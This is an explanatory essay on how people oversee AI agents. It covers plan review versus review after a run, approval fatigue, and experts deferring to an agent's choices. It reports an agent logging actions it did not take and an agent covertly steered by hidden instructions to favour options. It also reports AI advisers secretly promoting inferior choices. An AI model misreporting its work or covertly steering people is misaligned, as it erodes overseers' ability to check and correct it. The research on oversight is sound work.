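A person can check afterwards whether the agent departed from the plan by reading its record, which may include its actions, explanations and screenshots. The record also shows choices that weren't in the plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* notes that agents make many assumptions at points nobody can predict during planning. In each of the three studies it reports, 12 employees of a large technology company checked work by Magentic-UI.

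In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. A plan with the step "find the ticket prices" would have looked fine, because the problem arose only when the agent couldn't find one of the prices.

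The agent's log can also be wrong. During a food order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart when it had added only two, and the participant believed the log. Someone reviewing a database move should therefore check the new database as well as the agent's log.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, another was a short text with links to evidence, and the third was a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People used them to judge finished work:

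| Summary | Judged correctly when the result was wrong | Judged correctly when the result was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart, the summary that looks most like a plan, helped people least in spotting wrong results. The comparison is rough because each kind of summary was used with different tasks. But one person who accepted a wrong result found the process reasonable and thought they could have followed a similar one. Someone who reads only the plan could easily make the same mistake.

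In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the results were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
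| Confidence when people accepted a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Wrong results recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The paper doesn't give the counts in the last two rows, but they follow from its averages for accuracy and confidence. The detection rate was 54% with both displays. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer mistaken rejections, which could easily be chance. So the new display helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident when they were wrong.

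The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this false confidence. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display still showed a tick. In the database move, a similar display could tick "copy verified" just because the agent wrote that it had done so. Basing the tick on the comparison program's output would be safer.

The agent's written reasoning may also become less useful to reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

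### Hidden defects in finished code

People can test finished code as well as read it, so review after the run should work better for code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave six short Python tasks to each of 36 people, all of whom knew at least the basics of the language. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it with their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of supplied checks before they could submit it, but they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

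For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Each hidden defect belonged to a different program:

| What the program should do | Hidden defect | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 |
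| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request, even if another is earlier | 5 of 11 |
| Combine duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

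Plan review probably wouldn't have caught these. A plan for the billing program could correctly include "subtract refunds", and the agent could still write code that ignores them.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). Between the two rounds of three tasks, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed.

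| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it after these stages | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 |

The largest group of failures came early, with 23 of the 43 involving only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In another six, people relied on the required check alone. In five, they tested for a problem the code didn't have. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but misread it, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

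A reasonable test can easily miss the defect in the billing program. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal it, because the code handled cancellations correctly. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To choose that test, a reviewer has to think about how this particular program might fail.

People mostly didn't realise they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better clue than confidence. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The share of hidden defects fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. More experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

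In the second round, people did extra checks about as often as before, but they chose and interpreted them better. They recognised 54% of the defects, up from 31%, and fixed 51%, up from 28%. Both gains remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from realising that the experiment contained traps, as one participant suspected. At work, people rarely get such prompt feedback on the errors they missed, though a company could plant a few errors to provide it.

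The effect of an obvious failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

The tasks were short and the defects were planted, and reviewers on a real project would have far more code to check. Nobody reviewed a plan, so the study doesn't show whether review after the run is better or worse than plan review. It does suggest that a company shouldn't approve a plan casually, assuming that someone will catch any mistakes later.

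### Plan review and review after the run

For the database move, the choice between plan review and review after the run depends on when a problem becomes visible and whether anyone can still undo it:

| Problem | Reviewing the plan | Reviewing after the run |
|---|---|---|
| The plan deletes the old server before copying | Can prevent the loss | Finds the loss too late |
| The payroll program still needs the old server | Can prevent the disruption if the reviewer knows about payroll | May find it only when payroll fails |
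| The agent skips the comparison in an approved plan | Can't see it | Can find it if the record is complete |
| The copy is corrupt | Can't see it | Can find it by testing the new database |
| The agent compares only file names | Can catch it only if the plan specifies the method | Can find it in the commands or by testing the data |

In the last three cases, finding the problem after the run may be too late, because the agent has already deleted the old server. An enforced rule could block the deletion until a comparison succeeds, but it would be only as reliable as the comparison.

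It is better to split the job just before the step nobody can reverse. The reviewer first approves a plan that ends with the comparison. After that run, someone opens the new database and runs queries with known answers, such as the number of customers or the total of last month's invoices. If the results are right, that person approves the deletion as a separate job. The company pays for two servers for a little longer, but a person can check the actual result while the original data still exists.

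Some jobs have no convenient stopping point. When an agent negotiates by email, each message may depend on the last reply, and nobody can take back a sent message. For work like that, approving the overall plan is a poor substitute for reading the messages before they go out.

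## Do reviewers keep using their own judgement over many approvals?

Reviewing an agent's messages before it sends them only helps if the reviewer is still paying attention by the fiftieth message. Even an attentive reviewer can defer to the agent and adopt its opinion. Anthropic published an experiment on inattention in August 2026 and one on deference in October. The two problems need separate treatment because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

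### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The August experiment appeared in the announcement that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one routine permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

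The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's AI reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat over the session.

Fatigue does not explain all of this, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Reviewers who behaved like these testers would approve most dangerous commands even if they were never tired. Some testers may not have read the prompts, and others may have read them without recognising the risk.

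The fall from 17% to 5% also has more than one possible explanation. The announcement doesn't say how the researchers chose the moment for each tester, or how many testers were in each group. Unless they chose it at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts might have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The announcement also doesn't give the rate at which testers refused safe commands. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission requests in general. If the testers refused safe commands at about that rate, they could somewhat tell dangerous commands from safe ones early on, when they refused 17% of the dangerous ones, but hardly at all after 50 prompts, when they refused 5%.

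### What the person added

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that stopped whenever either the person or auto mode objected would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), about 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone (89.0%).

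The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their chance of catching a command had not depended on whether auto mode caught it, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. The missed commands probably looked less alarming to people too, so the testers were less likely to catch the commands for which their review was most needed.

If each session had 50 prompts, the testers would have answered 52,650 prompts to get those six extra blocks, or 8,775 for each one. That number would be higher in real work, where most sessions contain no dangerous command.

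This calculation covers a person who answers every prompt as it comes. It is weak evidence about someone who sees three carefully chosen requests a day, because the experiment had no such group. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database, but knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful than usual.

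The experiment also tested commands rather than plans, and Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than commands. The 13.6% is close to the 13% of flawed plans that people distrusted in the experiment by He and colleagues, but the tasks had little in common.

When auto mode launched, Willison objected to relying on an AI reviewer. He now accepts that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

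### Four choices and a coin flip

The decisions in the October trial had no wrong answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption on 50 professionals trained in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect.

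Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code studying data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for farms, and its board would expand the service only if it raised productivity by roughly 3–4%. The board hadn't defined productivity. The analysts had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
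|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| Method | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare farms directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Only those that enrolled | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |

Any of these choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The threshold was 3–4%, so a shift of that size was enough to change the answer.

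For each analyst, a separate coin flip set which option the agent would favour in each decision, and a fifth set which final recommendation it would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for the chosen option, never to falsify data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, so it would be wrong to say that the agent decided 86% of the choices. If the agent settles a share s of them and analysts make the rest independently, they will agree with the agent on half of the rest:

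s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86, so s = 0.72

This matches the trial's main estimate, in which the coin flip changed the chance of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points.

In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Their ordinary rate of changing their minds was therefore about 7%.

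When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they hadn't forgotten what happened.

The coin flip for the recommendation itself had a weaker effect, moving the choice by 17 points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. That analysis was exploratory, but the result fits the design of the task, because an analyst who had accepted four assumptions had little left to decide.

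### Was it wrong to follow the agent?

Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake in the usual sense. Many analysts probably had no view of their own to give up. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position on 77% of decisions, and that on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The analysts knew the statistics but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis.

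Using the agent may also have improved their work. Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without it, and 55% of their analyses had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The analysts weren't randomly assigned and one group was tiny, but these results would still give an employer good reason to keep the agent.

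The trial has other limits. It used one task with invented data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take a side, which would exaggerate the effect if agents were normally neutral. But agents seem to take sides even without being told to. When the researchers gave an agent no such instruction, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

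People can also follow an AI model towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions. Some advisers secretly aimed to promote an inferior option. These advisers shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points on financial questions and 20 on emotional ones, and most people still called them helpful.

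Advice doesn't always change behaviour, however. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, to another person, or to no adviser. People found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations didn't differ between the groups. One plausible reason is that people are far more likely to have existing feelings about giving money away than about how to weight farms in an average.

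### Plans with nothing wrong in them

Plans are full of choices like the ones the analysts made. A planner moving a database must decide whether to compare every record or only the totals, whether to work overnight or at the weekend, and how long to keep the old server after a successful copy. A competent engineer could defend deleting the server the same day to save money, or keeping it for a month so the company can switch back if someone finds a problem.

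A reviewer who checks such a plan for errors will find none and approve it, and the planner's preference then becomes the company's decision. Detection rates can't reveal this influence, because the plan has no flaw to detect. Asking the reviewer can't reveal it either, because the reviewer may sincerely explain the choice in the planner's own words. The researchers could measure the influence only because they had set the agent's preference at random.

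Whether reviewers keep using their own judgement matters most when many people use the same model. If a planner nearly always proposes quick deletion, every company that relies on it will tend to delete quickly, and each company's approval will look like an independent judgement.

Expertise seems to help people avoid bad work more than it helps them resist this kind of influence. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Participants who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to work more slowly so they could break the task down and check the agent's output. In the analysts' trial, where no option was invalid, neither experience nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence.

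An older experiment suggests that professionals may also be worse at admitting what influenced their judgement. According to an article in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and students listings with altered prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students acknowledged this, while the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

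### How overseeing an agent may wear people down

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi) argues that these failures, which it sums up as "oversight degrades the overseer", come from how developers build agents, and that asking people to be more careful won't fix them.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that the more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about the system's current state. They are therefore least prepared on the rare occasions when they have to take over. A database engineer who has approved 300 successful moves but hasn't carried one out for a year is in roughly this position when the next one goes wrong.

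Mitchell and colleagues extend this to agents in several steps:

1. The same person has to get a job done, authorise the agent's actions and foresee what might go wrong.
2. The agent produces dense material faster than that person can follow.
3. Since most requests are routine, the person falls back on quick judgements, and people don't easily switch to careful thinking in the middle of a task.
4. With less practice at the underlying work, the person gradually loses the skill to judge it.
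5. Developers may treat the resulting approvals as signs of success and train the next model on them.

If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed plans, training on their approvals will favour such plans and make later ones even easier to approve without thinking. This can happen without any developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop, and they don't show that it has happened in any particular system.

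The evidence for the other steps is uneven. The results from the 1,053 testers are decent evidence for the third step, at least within a single session. The claim about lost skill is plausible, but for AI agents it relies on self-reports and on research into other activities, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with an AI model's help. The Transmitter also reports a more worrying example from medicine. When 50 professional readers of mammograms used computer aids, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers. This shows that a tool can interfere with skilled judgement while people use it, but it doesn't show that skill fades over the years.

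Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a user evaluates what a search engine returns but authorises an agent's actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They are right about the difference, but people can learn to review better when they find out what they missed, as the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did. Approval prompts rarely show reviewers what they missed.

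Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who hope that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem, and several of their own proposals are changes to software. But they add that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can fix a job that requires someone to approve things for eight hours or rewards them for approving quickly.

### More output than anyone can read

Even a tireless reviewer would run out of time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the hours worked by interactive agents there outnumbered employees' hours six to one. They estimated how long each kind of employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the estimates, which assume 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a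 minute. An hour of reading therefore covers 250 × 60 ÷ 0.75 = 20,000 tokens, which gives the last column:

| Staff | Hours to read a week's output | Tokens that implies |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 8.5 million |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9% of the material, and checking code properly is much slower than reading prose. Anthropic's staff use agents unusually heavily, though, and a lot of what agents write isn't worth reading.

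These figures are a fairly good argument for reviewing plans. If a complex plan runs to 3,000–4,500 tokens, as *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* estimates for the planning stage, a person can read it in 9 to 14 minutes at this speed, although reading is the easiest part of the review.

Delays put pressure on reviewers to hurry. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for people account for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. One engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children who are as urgent about a juice box that needs opening as about a bleeding finger. Employees have responded by building agents that sort other agents' requests, so software now decides what many employees look at first.

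### Sending people fewer and riskier items

Of the proposed remedies, sorting requests by risk has the most direct experimental support. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as possible scams. Security analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many real scams per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Both the order of the queue and the explanations beside each email contributed significantly to these gains.

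The result calls for some caution because Microsoft was testing its own product and "up to" describes the best case. Putting the likeliest scams first would also raise the number found per minute, even if people read no more carefully. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence that people judged well, but much of it may have come from the explanations.

In plan review, if software forwards a share r of the flawed plans and the reviewer catches a share d of those, the reviewer stops r × d of all flawed plans. Suppose a reviewer who reads every plan catches 15% of the flawed ones. If software forwards 60% of the flawed plans and the reviewer, with far less to read, catches half of them, the reviewer stops 30% of all flawed plans, twice as many as before. If the shorter list doesn't improve the reviewer's attention, the catch rate stays at 15% and the total falls to 9%.

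There is some reason to expect reviewers to do better when flaws are common. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with many flawed robot plans, people caught at least half of them. But nobody tested the same people on a long list of mostly sound plans for comparison.

This remedy doesn't help with deference, because a plan to delete the old server on the same day won't be on a list of risky plans unless someone has already decided that the timing is a risk.

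### Planting errors to test reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses several in a row could be given a break, a different task or more training. They support the idea with earlier research but report no trial of their own.

Planting errors clearly works as a measurement, because the experiment with 1,053 testers was this kind of test. But the estimate for one person would be rough. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and at one planted error a week, even that estimate would take five months. Combining results across a team would be quicker and fairer.

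Planting errors may also make reviewers more careful, but this is less certain. Dissanayake and colleagues saw an encouraging improvement, but reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors and overlook the real ones. The software has to withdraw a planted step automatically if someone approves it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that managers could use the scores to monitor staff.

The limit on what breaks and rotations can achieve is more obvious. Even if fatigue caused all of the testers' decline, a perfect schedule of breaks would only have brought them back to 17%.

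### Recording a view before seeing the plan

Before the planner shows its answer, reviewers could write down what they would do. This addresses deference, because people tend to stay close to the first opinion they hear. For the database move, the reviewer might write "compare every record, keep the old server for a month" before opening the plan.

The analysts' trial offers mixed, indirect evidence. Analysts who had taken a side kept their view 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, so having a view made some difference, but 60% gave it up within the hour. The researchers didn't randomly assign analysts to state a view, so those who did may have been more confident to begin with.

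The surest benefit of the note is that it leaves a record. If the reviewer wrote "a month" and then approved same-day deletion, anyone can see that the planner changed the reviewer's mind and ask why, though the reason may be a good one. Without the note, the approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer thought about it.

Writing an outline takes time, so it makes sense only for consequential plans, and perhaps only for the two or three choices that matter. A quicker version is to have the planner list those choices and give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view first, as the researchers suggest. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, thinks an instruction in AGENTS.md telling the agent to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently could achieve much of this. That would take almost no effort to try, but agents don't reliably follow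 such files, and the trial didn't test whether hearing both sides reduces deference.

### Adding a second reviewer

Two people will still miss most dangerous commands if both are clicking through prompts. If each catches 13.6% of them and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%. At the rate for long sessions, 5% each, they catch just under 10%. Each may also read less carefully because the other is there. Adding auto mode to one tester helped far more than a second tester could have.

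Mitchell and colleagues recommend an extra human check only for consequential actions, done by someone who doesn't benefit from the action going ahead. This is sensible, since a user who wants a database moved by Friday is a poor judge of whether to wait until Monday. The paper cites no figure for how many more errors this would catch.

On questions of judgement, a second reviewer is useful only if their opinion comes from a different source than the first reviewer's. Someone who reads the same plan sees the same arguments. The agent in the analysts' trial chose consistently when nobody had told it what to favour, so someone who asks the same model for advice will probably get the same preference. It would be better to describe the job to a colleague and ask how long they would keep the old server before showing them the plan.
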